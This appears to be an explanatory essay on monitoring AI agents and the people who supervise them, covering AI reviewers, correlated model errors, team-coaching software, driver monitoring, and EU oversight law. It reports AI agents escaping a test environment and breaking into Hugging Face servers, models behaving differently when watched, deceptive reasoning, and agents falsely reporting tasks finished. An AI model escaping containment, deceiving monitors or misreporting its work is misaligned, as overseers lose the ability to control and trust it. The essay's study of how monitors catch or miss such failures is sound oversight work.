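OpenAI's AI reviewer reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. Diario TI's *OpenAI* adds that the reviewer has the same context the agent had when it acted. Anthropic's auto mode, by contrast, withholds the agent's reasoning from the reviewer. The reasoning may reveal an intention to deceive before any action does, but it may also persuade the reviewer that a bad action was justified. Anthropic regards the two approaches as complementary, since a reviewer that doesn't see the reasoning can catch a harmful action that misleading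 reasoning would excuse, while one that does see it can catch harmful reasoning behind an innocent-looking action.

If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent reads the rest of the record, reconstructs the order of events and can run code to test what happened. For sensitive work, another automated check compares the record with network logs before the system alerts a person. The logs are useful because they don't depend on what the monitored agent wrote about itself.

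A company can also test its monitors by replaying a past failure. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI hadn't switched on its monitors for those tests. When it later replayed the agents' behaviour, its current monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

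OpenAI improved its monitors after the attack, when it already knew what the attack looked like, so the replay is weak evidence that they would catch a new kind of failure. Diario TI notes that nobody outside the company has published a check of this result. A real escape in September is better evidence. The monitors detected it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But detected cases don't show how many others the monitors missed.

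Planted faults give a more direct measure, as they do for human reviewers, if they resemble the faults agents actually produce. Developers report that a capable model may behave differently when it is watched, so results from a staged test may not hold in ordinary work. Those results may also stop applying when the company installs a new model. Help Net Security points out that a monitor keeps applying rules based on the old model's behaviour until someone updates them.

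### Why two models can miss the same fault

Some developers choose an AI reviewer from a different company than their agent, hoping it will have different weaknesses. Suppose the agent and the reviewer would each judge 90 of 100 claims correctly. If their errors were unrelated, the reviewer would on average miss only one of the agent's ten errors. But if both are wrong on the same seven claims, the reviewer will probably miss seven of the ten.

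The overall agreement between the two models hardly shows this difference. They are both right or both wrong on 82 claims in the first case and on 94 in the second. Researchers can correct for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here the expected agreement is 0.82, so the result is 0 in the first case and 0.67 in the second. A result of 1 would mean the two models always fail on the same claims.

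A simpler measure is how often two models give the same wrong answer to questions they both get wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) applied it to two collections of test results, one with 349 models and one with 71, and found substantial agreement. In the smaller collection, two related models from Meta gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both missed. For Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, the figure was more than 99%, although neither company has announced any connection between them. Using a reviewer model from another company therefore doesn't guarantee independence. More accurate models also tended to agree more often when both were wrong, so the problem may not disappear as models improve.

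In one study, AI models that got the same problem wrong chose the same wrong answer far more often than chance would predict. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 test problems that all 37 models in the study got wrong, each with nine wrong answers to choose from. If the models had chosen among the wrong answers at random, the most popular one would have attracted about 23% of the models. The actual share averaged roughly 60%, and ranged from about 23% to 100% depending on the problem.

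Voting among models doesn't solve the problem either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and made unrelated errors, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not identify which one.

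These tests may overstate the risk for a reviewer, because checking an answer can be easier than producing one. A reviewer that would itself have searched for the wrong town may still notice that the town in the search doesn't match the one on the policy. The tests may also understate the risk, because a fluent draft can mislead a reviewer that would have decided the claim correctly on its own.

A reviewer may also favour work that resembles its own. If the agent and the reviewer share a model, the agent's draft is likely to rest on assumptions that the reviewer would have made too. The overconfident reviewing agents in Kaddour and colleagues' study shared a model with the agents they reviewed, so this bias could explain their overconfidence. But the comparison didn't include reviewers based on other models, so the reviewing agents may have been overconfident about any code.

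Checks that look independent can also share an agent's blind spots. Help Net Security describes how code, tests and documents written by agents accumulate over months until both agents and human reviewers use them to decide what is normal. A test written by an agent may leave out the case that the agent got wrong.

### People share blind spots too

People's errors overlap too, so a person would not necessarily be a better second reviewer. The contractors who helped train CriticGPT usually rated their own critiques higher than independent raters did. Two handlers who took the same training course may both misread the same policy clause.

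People can also miss the same faults as an AI monitor. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers refused about 15% of the dangerous commands that auto mode blocked, but only 6 of the 116 (about 5%) that it allowed. If their errors had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116. Some dangerous commands probably look harmless to both people and classifiers.

Auto mode alone caught 937 commands and the testers alone caught 143. Together they would have caught 943, only six more than auto mode alone. A careful expert who knows the system would presumably add more than a paid tester at the end of a long session. The experiment didn't include a second AI model, and whether one would add more than the testers did depends on which of those 116 commands it would recognise.

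The choice of reviewer may matter less than the evidence the reviewer has. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* concludes that more reliable answers have to come from better individual models or from giving models reliable source material, because agreement among models doesn't make their answers more reliable. For the refused claim, the insurer could use a short program to compare the town in the agent's search with the town on the policy. The program would catch that particular mistake even if the handler and every available model missed it.

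## Can software monitor the people in the team?

An AI reviewer that checks an agent's drafts can't detect whether the claims handler still reads them. That requires software that monitors the handler, for example by recording her actions, her messages to colleagues or where she looks. In experiments, such software has helped people coordinate in simple simulated tasks, but feedback on how teams talk has not clearly improved their results. Many cars already monitor their drivers, and some drivers have learned to pass the sensors' checks without paying more attention.

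### How an AI coach detects conflicting plans

*Socratic* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduces an AI coach that watches a team at work and interrupts when its members seem to have incompatible plans. In one test task, two movers have to carry three boxes to a truck, and each box is so heavy that both have to lift it. They can take the boxes in any order but must choose the same one each time. Each mover sees only part of the scene, and they can't talk to each other.

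Socratic first learns how people behave from recordings of participants who do the task and mark which box they are heading for. It uses these recordings to estimate how likely a person with a certain goal is to make each move, and how people's goals change during the task.

During a new task, the coach sees the moves but has to infer the goals. Suppose a mover is equally likely to want any of the three boxes. To use invented numbers, a step to the left has a probability of 70% if she wants box 1, 20% if she wants box 2 and 10% if she wants box 3. After one step to the left, the probability that she wants box 1 is 70%. After two, it is

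0.7² / (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²) ≈ 91%

This simplified calculation assumes that she doesn't change her mind between steps, whereas Socratic allows for that.

The coach then predicts two scores, one for the plans it has inferred and one for the best plans the team could follow from its current position. It interrupts only if

score with the best plans − score with the inferred plans > cost of interrupting + safety margin

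In the moving task, the score is 150 minus the number of time steps the team needs. Seo and colleagues set the penalty for an interruption at 1 and the margin at 5. The coach therefore interrupts if better plans would save 8 steps, but not if they would save 4.

The rule compares predicted scores because different goals aren't always a problem. In the second task, for example, a police car and a fire truck rescue flood victims. They should split up to reach some victims but must repair a bridge together to reach others.

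When the coach interrupts, it pauses the task and recommends a plan. The participant has to click a button to continue, but she can ignore the advice.

### Did the coaching help?

In the first experiment, 40 people did each task four times, and Seo and colleagues used the 160 recordings per task to train the coach. In the second, they randomly assigned 30 people to work with the coach and 30 to work without it. Teams with the coach needed about 59 steps to move the boxes, including a penalty for interruptions, compared with 71 for teams without it. They also rescued an average of 6.1 of the 7 flood victims, compared with 5.3. Both differences were statistically significant. The coach interrupted about four times on average in the moving task and twice in the flood task.

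Every participant worked with a simulated robot, so the experiment tested the coach on teams with an AI member. But the robot was much simpler than a current AI agent. The researchers had worked out its behaviour in advance, and participants couldn't ask it what it was going to do.

The coach could also see the whole scene, while the participants could see only part of it, so some of the benefit may have come from this extra information. A display of the robot's position might have helped just as much. The experiment can't rule this out because the comparison group received no help.

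An insurer would find it harder to build such a coach for a claims office. Seo and colleagues used tasks with a clear score and a short list of possible goals, each tied to a place on the screen. A claims handler's intention to question a receipt is not tied to a place on the screen, and she may not form it until she has read the file.

### Feedback on how a team talks

In *tAIfa*, Almutairi, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested software that gives a team feedback on its conversation. It collects the team's messages from Slack, a workplace chat program, and calculates each member's share of the words, the emotional tone, and how similarly members use common words such as pronouns and articles. A language model also assesses whether members use one another's expertise, speak as a group, respond promptly and stay on task. The software then writes a private message to each member and a public one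 to the team, with examples of what went well and suggestions for improvement.

The experiment involved 54 people in 18 teams of three. Each team discussed three survival scenarios, such as being stranded on a desert island, and ranked a list of items by usefulness. The researchers compared these rankings with experts' rankings. All teams saw their scores after each task, but only ten also received feedback from tAIfa.

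By the third task, teams with feedback talked for an average of 8.8 minutes, compared with 6.5 for the others, and their members contributed more often. These teams scored 57% on the task, compared with 46%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their members rated team cohesion slightly but not significantly lower, and reported more effort across the three tasks.

Even the evidence that teams talked for longer with feedback is weaker than Almutairi and colleagues report. Their test found a significant difference, but it seems to have counted each team three times, once per member. If each team is counted once, a difference this large would occur about one time in ten even if the feedback had no effect.

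Almutairi and colleagues suggest that scores didn't clearly improve because the feedback was about communication and gave no advice on how to solve the task. The sessions also lasted only about an hour, which is little time for a new team to change its habits. Some participants complained that tAIfa misunderstood slang or took comments out of context, and one thought that about 20% of its information was wrong.

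Earlier software tried to predict teams' results from their conversations. *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams* (2022) estimated how well people understood their teammates, and reports that a measure based on messages and decisions explained 51% of the variation in teams' final performance. A measure based only on the first quarter of the messages explained 8%. That was more than the roughly 3% explained by a standard test of social perception, but too little to identify struggling teams reliably. The paper also estimates that interventions by an AI system would improve performance by 4%, but this figure comes from simulated teams.

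### What DARPA's AI advisers achieved

DARPA (2019), the United States military's research agency, announced a programme to develop AI systems with basic social skills. According to DARPA's *ASIST*, such a system should infer what its human partners want and know, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. It should also predict what they will need and help them keep a shared understanding of the situation.

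*Individual and team profiling to support theory of mind* (Bendell, Williams and colleagues, 2024) analysed one of the programme's experiments, in which 113 teams of three people searched a collapsed building in the computer game Minecraft. Each team had a medic, an engineer and a transporter, who had different abilities and information. Six research groups each built an AI adviser, and each adviser worked with 14 teams. Another 14 teams had a human adviser and 15 had none. The AI advisers could follow what players did and saw, but the researchers didn't tell them where the victims were or let them rescue anyone.

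Overall, the type of adviser made no significant difference to the mission score, but teams without an adviser lost more time when players got trapped in unstable rooms. The AI advisers seemed to raise the scores of teams whose members mostly tested poorly on both task skills and teamwork skills, and may have lowered the scores of teams that tested well on both.

If this finding held up, an organisation could give advisers only to the teams that need them. But the comparison covered just 53 teams, and only 29 teams in the experiment had either a human adviser or no adviser, so some of the groups compared must have been very small. Bendell and colleagues also grouped the six AI advisers together in the analysis, so the result doesn't show which of them helped.

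*Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* (Bendell, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment involving 1,095 bomb-disposal missions with two AI advisers. Teams with higher scores rated their own teamwork much higher than other teams did, but rated their adviser about the same. Users' ratings are therefore not a reliable way for a company to decide whether an AI adviser is improving results.

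The programme also doesn't settle whether theory of mind helps an AI adviser. *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the advisers could do their job, perhaps even optimally, without reasoning about what people were thinking.

*TRIBE* (Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and colleagues, 2026) used software to analyze transcripts from 222 of the Minecraft rescue missions. The software identified 12 topics, which are sets of words that tend to occur together. It then sorted the missions into eight groups according to how much the team talked about each topic. The groups' average scores ranged from 421 to 635.

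The software correctly predicted the group for 47% of missions from the first tenth of the conversation, compared with 16% for always guessing the largest group. By the halfway point it was right for 90%, but by then it had read half of the text that determined the group. It did not predict scores, which varied widely within each group.

Each team completed two missions, and the four highest-scoring groups consisted mostly of second missions, so the groups partly reflect experience. Jalal-Kamali and colleagues argue that the groups capture more than improvement in scores, because scores alone are much worse at distinguishing first missions from second ones. But a manager already knows whether a team is new to a task, so she would want to know how well the software predicts results among equally experienced teams.

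The way teams talked changed in a different pattern when they had an AI adviser than when they had none. With five of the six advisers, teams moved into lower-scoring groups slightly more often than into higher-scoring ones. The exception was the adviser from the University of Southern California, where several of the researchers work. Its teams were often in low-scoring groups and so had more room to improve. Jalal-Kamali and colleagues think the experiment assigned weaker teams to this adviser and stronger teams to no adviser. But they judged the teams by how the teams talked while receiving advice, so the advisers may have caused part of the difference.

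Both tAIfa and the DARPA advisers were tested on teams made up only of people. The software commented on the work but did none of it, so these experiments don't show whether such advice would help a handler who works with an AI agent.

### How drivers adapt to monitoring

The most widespread software for monitoring human supervisors is in cars. A partly automated car can steer and keep its distance from other vehicles, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. People's attention tends to lapse during the long quiet periods of this kind of monitoring.

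*Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, describes two month-long studies by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In one, 29 volunteers drove a Volvo with a system called Pilot Assist. They were much more likely to check their phones, eat or do similar things with the system on than when driving unassisted. IIHS reports that one of the three groups of volunteers was distracted more than 30% of the time while using the system.

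The other study followed 14 people who were new to partial automation as they drove a Tesla with Autopilot. The car measured force on the steering wheel and reminded drivers to pay attention if it detected none. If they didn't respond, the warnings escalated, and eventually the car locked them out of Autopilot. Quartz reports that drivers triggered 3,858 warnings over more than 12,000 miles. Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders rose by 26%, but the rate at which they escalated fell by 64%.

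Drivers responded to the reminders in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the wheel, according to CarSifu's *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech*. But many drivers learned the timing of the reminders, and some used this knowledge to keep doing what was distracting them. The institute's president, David Harkey, said in IoT World Today's *Study Finds Drivers Distracted by Automated Technology* that drivers can learn that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds".

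The sensor also raised false alarms. In about half of the warnings, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but hadn't moved it enough. All 14 drivers received reminders, so the study can't show how attentive they would have been without them.

Cameras measure attention more directly. Shu (2026), in *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars*, reports that the European Union requires distraction warning systems in all new cars, whether or not they can steer themselves. The rule took effect in July 2026. Watson's *So hat dich dein Auto im Blick* explains that the rule doesn't explicitly require a camera, but that manufacturers need one to track where the driver is looking. Above 50 km/h, the system warns drivers who look at places such as the touchscreen or the footwell for more than 3.5 seconds. Between 20 and 50 km/h, the limit is 6 seconds. Drivers can switch the system off,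 but it comes back on when they restart the car.

A driver can't pass a camera-based attention check by nudging the wheel, but could still learn to pass it by looking up every three seconds. The system allows drivers to look away for 3.5 seconds, during which a car at 120 km/h travels about 117 metres.

American regulators are planning to test a more elaborate system. National Law Review's *NHTSA Initiates the Process for a Contextual Driver Monitoring System Study* (2026) describes a proposed experiment with 48 people in a driving simulator. Some would drive with a system that monitors their gaze and head position, and others with one that also tracks their heart rate, how they handle the car and whether they look at hazards. Without an unmonitored group, the study couldn't show how much either system improves safety.

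### When people satisfy the measure

A camera can show that a driver's eyes are on the road, but not that she has noticed a truck braking ahead. Talking time is an even weaker measure. Almutairi and colleagues cite research showing that teams whose members know one another's expertise coordinate better while communicating less. A tool that gives higher scores for more conversation could therefore rate such a team poorly. In the Minecraft experiment, capable teams without an adviser tended to communicate too much, placing too many of the markers meant for sharing information.

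A measure that can't identify good work may still identify some clear failures. A driver who looks at her phone for four seconds isn't watching the road, and a handler who approves a claim without opening the receipt hasn't checked it. Alerting people to such lapses makes sense. But a handler who opens the receipt may not read it, so an insurer shouldn't rank handlers by how many receipts they open.

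Once people know what the software measures, they can also change their behaviour just enough to satisfy it, as the Tesla drivers did. Almutairi and colleagues warn that simple measures of teamwork encourage people to "game" the system. If a handler learns that the software records whether she opens each receipt, she may open each one and close it without reading it.

More complicated measures may be harder to satisfy without doing the work, but they are harder for people to understand and challenge. The insurer gets better evidence by planting errors in drafts, because a handler has to find the errors to pass. The evidence is better only if she can't identify those drafts by other signs.

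### Surveillance and the law

Software that monitors teamwork may need a lot of information about workers. The DARPA advisers had access to every survey that players filled in before their missions, including questions about their attitudes to working in groups and a test of how well they read emotions in other people's eyes. An employer might have to give its staff similar tests if it wanted to provide advisers only to the teams most likely to benefit. Unlike volunteers in a game, employees may feel that they can't refuse when a manager asks them to take these tests.

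Developers can limit what managers see. tAIfa, for example, sends individual feedback privately and bases it only on the current conversation. But Almutairi and colleagues suggest that later versions could draw on people's past performance and personality traits, and that managers could use the system to give feedback more often. Employers may later use the same software to evaluate workers who accepted it for private coaching.

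Records of a person's attention can also be used as evidence against them. Watson expects that after accidents, people will want to know how often the car had warned the driver. An insurer could use a handler's records to blame her for a wrong refusal, even if the insurer had given her far more drafts than anyone could read carefully. The same records could help her show that her workload was too high, but only if she has access to them.

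Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned the use of AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidance limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices. The ban therefore probably doesn't cover tAIfa's scoring of the emotional tone of typed messages, but it would cover software that judged workers' moods from their faces in video calls.

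The Act doesn't count fatigue or pain as emotions, so an employer can still use software that detects when a pilot or a truck driver is tired. The Commission interprets the safety exception as protecting life and health but not property, so an insurer could not use it to justify scanning handlers' faces for boredom or frustration to prevent wrong payments. Recording whether a handler opened a receipt doesn't infer an emotion, so the ban doesn't cover it. But the Act generally classifies AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance or behaviour as high-risk, which means they are legal but subject to stricter rules.

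## Must monitoring remain a human task?

Software already collects evidence about agents, evaluates their work and monitors the people who supervise them. People still have to answer for the results and set the standards. Some argue that monitoring must therefore remain a human task, but neither responsibility requires anyone to watch an agent work. Some also argue that only people can check the monitoring itself or recognise when a system faces a problem it can't handle. This shows that an agent needs an outside check, which doesn't have to be a person. European law mostly requires a person who is able to intervene, and rarely one who looks at every result.

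### Answering for a decision

Ali Shah, who advises companies on responsible AI at the consultancy Accenture, said in a February 2026 podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute that somebody should be accountable for what a business does to people. A loan applicant, for example, relies on a person having helped to make the decision. Shah considers this central to what people owe one another.

The argument is strongest when a decision goes against someone. A customer whose insurance claim is refused can ask the claims handler for her reasons and dispute them. The handler can admit a mistake and bear the consequences. An AI agent can also write an explanation, but it can't lose its job or pay compensation. If no person followed how the decision was made, the insurer may have nobody who can honestly explain it.

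However, people often answer for things they did not watch. A restaurant owner must answer for a case of food poisoning even if she was away that evening. Baum and colleagues defend this by separating answerability, which means owing others one's reasons, from blame. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that nobody can answer for a harm she had no opportunity to avoid. Baum and colleagues reply that a person who had no chance to prevent a particular harm when it happened may still have had an earlier chance to take precautions against harms of that type. The head of a research group may not foresee that her agent will send a confidential draft to the wrong person, but she could have limited what it may send. She therefore owes an answer, but she is open to blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened.

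On this account, a claims handler who received the agent, its rules and her daily quota from her employer is less responsible than the people who chose them. Baum and colleagues add that an agent's user and its developer can both be fully responsible for the same harm, because responsibility isn't a fixed quantity to divide up. Most claims agents work for organisations, but Baum and colleagues developed their account for a single person who supervises agents, and they say it needs further work before it covers organisations.

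Placing a person beside a machine can obscure who is responsible. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people may misattribute responsibility to someone who had limited control over an automated system. The name refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. As EPIC summarises the idea, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. A column in The Observer applies the term to the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France plane and the safety driver of a self-driving Uber car.

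Johann Laux, who studies the law of human oversight, gave another example in the Oxford podcast. After two Boeing aircraft crashed, people blamed the pilots until it emerged that an automated system had kept pushing the planes' noses down.

The Uber case is less clear. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) recounts that the driver was watching a television show on her phone when the car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Investigators found that her distraction kept her from acting in time, and that Uber's system did not do enough to ensure that she supervised the car. She was not just a scapegoat, because she could have looked up, but Uber had given her a job that people do badly.

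Only part of the argument holds up. Someone has to answer for the agent's decisions, and that person needs the power to take precautions and the records to explain what happened. An insurer that makes a handler approve more drafts than she can read has someone to blame, but it doesn't meet this requirement.

### Deciding what counts as good

A second argument is that no monitor can judge performance without a standard, and the right standard depends on human purposes, which change with circumstances. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) makes this argument about officials such as judges, police officers and social workers, although he doubts that human oversight works. These officials have to treat everyone equally by following rules, but also respond to each person's situation. Public policies have vague and conflicting goals, and no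 formula can settle the right balance between rules and discretion. An algorithm that applies rules set in advance can't adapt to a case that nobody foresaw.

A claims office has the same difficulty. A rule that customers must submit receipts may work well in an ordinary week. But after a flood destroys customers' receipts, an agent that applies the rule will refuse people the insurer meant to pay, and a program that checks the agent's drafts against the rule will find nothing wrong.

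Part of this argument is dated, because Green was writing mainly about systems that calculate risk scores from fixed data. A language model can read a customer's letter about the flood and take it into account, though it may still overlook what matters. Kilov and colleagues (2025), whom Baum and colleagues cite, found that language models did well on ready-made ethical cases but had trouble telling morally relevant facts from irrelevant detail. Newer models may do better. But someone still has to decide whether the insurer would rather pay some false claims or refuse some genuine ones, and although a model might predict that decision correctly, this wouldn't give it the authority to make it.

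People may not know their standards until they see results. Baum and colleagues imagine that the research head's agent declines meetings on her behalf, each time for a good reason. Over a week, most of the declined requests come from students she supervises, because students tend to ask at short notice. She had never written down that students should take priority, and she only realises that she wants this when she sees the pattern.

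She therefore has to check from time to time what the agent does and revise her instructions. But she would not have found the problem by watching the agent decline any one meeting. A weekly list of declined requests, which software can prepare, would have shown it much more clearly.

The argument gives weaker support for letting individuals apply their own judgement to each case. Green cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges often overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant, which increased detention. Judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some with AI recommendations. They were no more likely to follow a system designed to reduce bias than one that was not, and tended to put their company's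 interests above fairness.

People therefore have to choose the standards and keep revising them, but they don't have to check every case themselves. When they do check cases, someone should review how they apply the standards.

### Who checks the checker?

Bainbridge asked in "Ironies of Automation" who notices when the alarm system isn't working. If an alarm stays silent, either the plant is running well or the alarm has broken. A company can install a second device to monitor the alarm, but that device can also break without anyone noticing, and so can a third. If every automated monitor needs another monitor, it may seem that only a person can end the series.

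But a person can also fail silently, as a handler does when she approves drafts without reading them. If a team leader checks her work, someone has to check the team leader. Bainbridge did not think that a human monitor solved the problem either, and called the monitor's job "an impossible task". In a passage that the EDPS quotes, she explains that an operator can't check in real time whether a computer is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable.

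Every monitor may itself need monitoring, and nobody can end that regress, but extra checks can reduce the risk. If two monitors each miss 10% of faults and their errors are unrelated, together they miss 1%. A third such monitor would reduce this to 0.1%. The gain is much smaller if the monitors tend to miss the same faults, as AI models often do. A check that uses different evidence, such as how claims eventually ended, may help more than another opinion on the same draft.

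Each further check can also be much simpler than the one before, just as testing an alarm takes less work than watching the plant. For example, an insurer could insert 50 known faults into a month's drafts. If its AI reviewer normally catches 90% of such faults, the reviewer should find about 45. If it finds only 30, then almost certainly either the reviewer has got worse or the inserted faults have become harder to catch. Software can insert the faults and count how many the reviewer finds, and confirming that the test ran takes a minute.

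At some point, the remaining risk is too small to justify another check. Deciding where that point lies means judging how much harm is acceptable. People are therefore needed to set standards and answer for results, but the regress does not show that a person is a better monitor than a machine.

### Recognising the limits of one's knowledge

The EDPS analysis warns that automated systems often can't reliably assess the limits of their own abilities. It gives the example of a Tesla on autopilot that failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky in 2016, which led to a fatal crash. A system that has not detected a truck has no basis for signalling doubt about it. According to this argument, if AI systems lack metacognition, a person has to watch for situations the systems can't handle.

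The claim that monitoring must remain a human task is too strong as a general claim about current AI. Agents' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well after long searches, although it was a poor guide halfway through. AI code reviewers did barely better than chance. But people aren't reliably better than AI. Those who solved LSAT problems with ChatGPT were only slightly more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

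An organisation can also use a system's confidence without assuming that it is accurate. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, point to a method called conformal prediction, in which the system proposes a set of answers that is very likely to contain the right one. Suppose an insurer's system gives a score to each of three decisions: pay in full, pay in part or refuse. The insurer takes 1,000 old claims for which it knows the right decision and looks up the score the system gave that decision. It then finds the score that 95% of the right decisions met or exceeded.

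For each new claim, the system lists every decision that reaches this score. If the new claims resemble the old ones, the list will contain the right decision about 95% of the time. The system goes ahead if the list has only one decision, and a handler chooses if it has several. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people and systems together were more accurate on certain tasks when the people could choose only from such a list.

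The 95% is an average over all claims, so the decisions the system makes alone may be less accurate. Suppose it makes 800 of 1,000 decisions alone. About 50 of the 1,000 lists will lack the right decision. If all 50 are among the 800, more than 6% of the automatic decisions will be wrong. The average may also no longer hold when claims change, for example after a flood.

The EDPS also points out that even a system that detects its own uncertainty may carry on unless its designers have given it a way to hand the case to a person. Someone therefore has to build in that step and test the system's confidence estimates from outside, especially on unfamiliar cases. Much of this testing can be automated. A person has to be available when the system hands over a case, but doesn't have to watch it the rest of the time.

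### The case against relying on human oversight

Green goes further than these replies and argues that laws requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on governments' use of algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

Restrictions on solely automated decisions are the easiest to evade, because an agency can add a person who approves everything. Britain's data protection regulator has said that such rubber-stamping doesn't count as human involvement. But none of the documents that call for meaningful involvement defines it precisely.

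According to Green, most research suggests that people can't reliably do what any of these policies requires. Police in London, for example, believed matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct about three times as often as they were actually correct. In Detroit, police arrested a man solely because of a match that was clearly wrong.

If people can't catch an algorithm's errors, requiring them to do so may only make a bad algorithm acceptable. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court acknowledged that a tool for predicting whether defendants would be arrested again was imperfect, but still allowed judges to consider its scores in sentencing as long as they used their discretion. That discretion protects defendants only if judges can recognise a misleading score. Laux said in the Oxford Internet Institute podcast that people tend to trust an AI system more when they hear that a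 person is involved, and that this trust is misplaced if the person is ineffective.

Green also cites contrary evidence from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an evaluation found that child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. He defines oversight as human judgement at the moment when an algorithm makes a particular prediction or decision, so his evidence has little bearing on people who set an agent's limits in advance or measure its results afterwards.

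Green proposes conditions on the use of algorithms rather than letting them decide alone. A government agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits a decision, and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. It would have to publish the justification and win public approval before using the algorithm. It should not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, even with oversight. An insurer that followed the same principle would test how many planted errors its handlers catch before telling customers that a person checks every refusal.

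### Four conditions for effective oversight

Green asks whether people succeed at oversight. Sterz and colleagues take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and from this they derive four conditions for its success. The EDPS describes cases that show what happens when some of these conditions are missing.

The overseer first needs causal power, the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three groups with different levels of support. Advisers were allowed to override it, but they had little causal power in practice because they had too much work and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

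She also needs what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it. The Boeing pilots lacked this because they had received little information or training about the system that pushed the plane's nose down.

The third condition is self-control, meaning that the overseer can decide what to do and carry it out. Exhaustion or the job itself can take this away. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles and has so little to do that any normal person's mind would wander.

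Finally, she has to want to reduce the risk, which they call having fitting intentions. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and the government demanded money back when the two differed. Staff were responsible for reviewing the demands, but management set targets for the number of demands, and many employees processed them without a proper review.

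Sterz and colleagues argue that someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk. This helps to explain what is wrong with a moral crumple zone, where the operator takes the blame although she lacked the power, knowledge or self-control that would have made her responsible.

None of the conditions requires the overseer to watch continuously. An alert, or a tool that selects outputs for her to review, could give her access to what matters. Sterz and colleagues even exclude measuring a system's performance from their definition of oversight, though an overseer may also have that task.

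Sterz and colleagues offer the conditions as a definition. They don't test whether people who meet them catch more errors, or say how much knowledge or power is enough in a given job. Measures that help with one condition may undermine another. For example, an overseer who has to explain her decisions may pay closer attention, but if she must file a report every time she overrides the system, she may stop overriding it. The list is most useful for finding out why an arrangement fails, and showing that one works still requires the evidence Green demands.

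### Oversight before the agent acts

All four conditions are harder to meet when an agent takes hundreds of small actions an hour. For such agents, Baum and colleagues want people to do much of their oversight in advance.

An insurer's instructions to a claims agent would state the purpose (settle valid claims quickly) and the limits of the agent's authority (pay no more than 500 dollars). They would also give considerations for cases that no rule covers, such as giving customers the benefit of the doubt if a flood destroyed their papers, and say when to involve a person, for example when two documents conflict. After a week, someone at the insurer would review the agent's decisions and improve the instructions.

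This works only if people can read what the agent did. Baum and colleagues say that a system that produces a million written justifications fails this test, even if every one is correct, because nobody can read that many. Revised instructions also have to reach the agent quickly enough to affect the decisions that people will review next.

Current agents may not be dependable enough for this. In a study that Baum and colleagues cite, Shapira and colleagues tested live agents and found eleven kinds of failure, including reporting a task as finished when it wasn't. Baum and colleagues conclude that organisations should postpone high-risk uses of agents if the requirements can't be met.

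They also discuss the objection that oversight in advance creates an illusion of control. An organisation can write instructions, schedule reviews and keep records without changing anything the agent does. Baum and colleagues accept this, and say their requirements make such empty oversight easier to recognise but can't prevent it.

Another difficulty is that reviewing a week's decisions is itself monitoring. Someone who skims the weekly record may miss as much as someone who approves each action, and will find some harms too late to undo them. Baum and colleagues partly address this by keeping live intervention for situations the instructions specify. But they offer no experiment comparing their approach with step-by-step approval, and they say it is an open question how much material reviewers can handle before they stop paying attention.

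Oversight in advance therefore addresses the arguments about responsibility and standards better than it addresses the problem of limited attention. It lets people make the decisions that only they can, but someone or something still has to check whether the agent follows them.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. These duties were due to take effect from August 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. When the delay was still a proposal, Laux said in the Oxford Internet Institute podcast that the EU wanted it because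 the technical standards were missing. These standards are supposed to explain how organisations can provide oversight in practice.

The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it:

| Duty | Who has it | Does it require a human watcher? |
|---|---|---|
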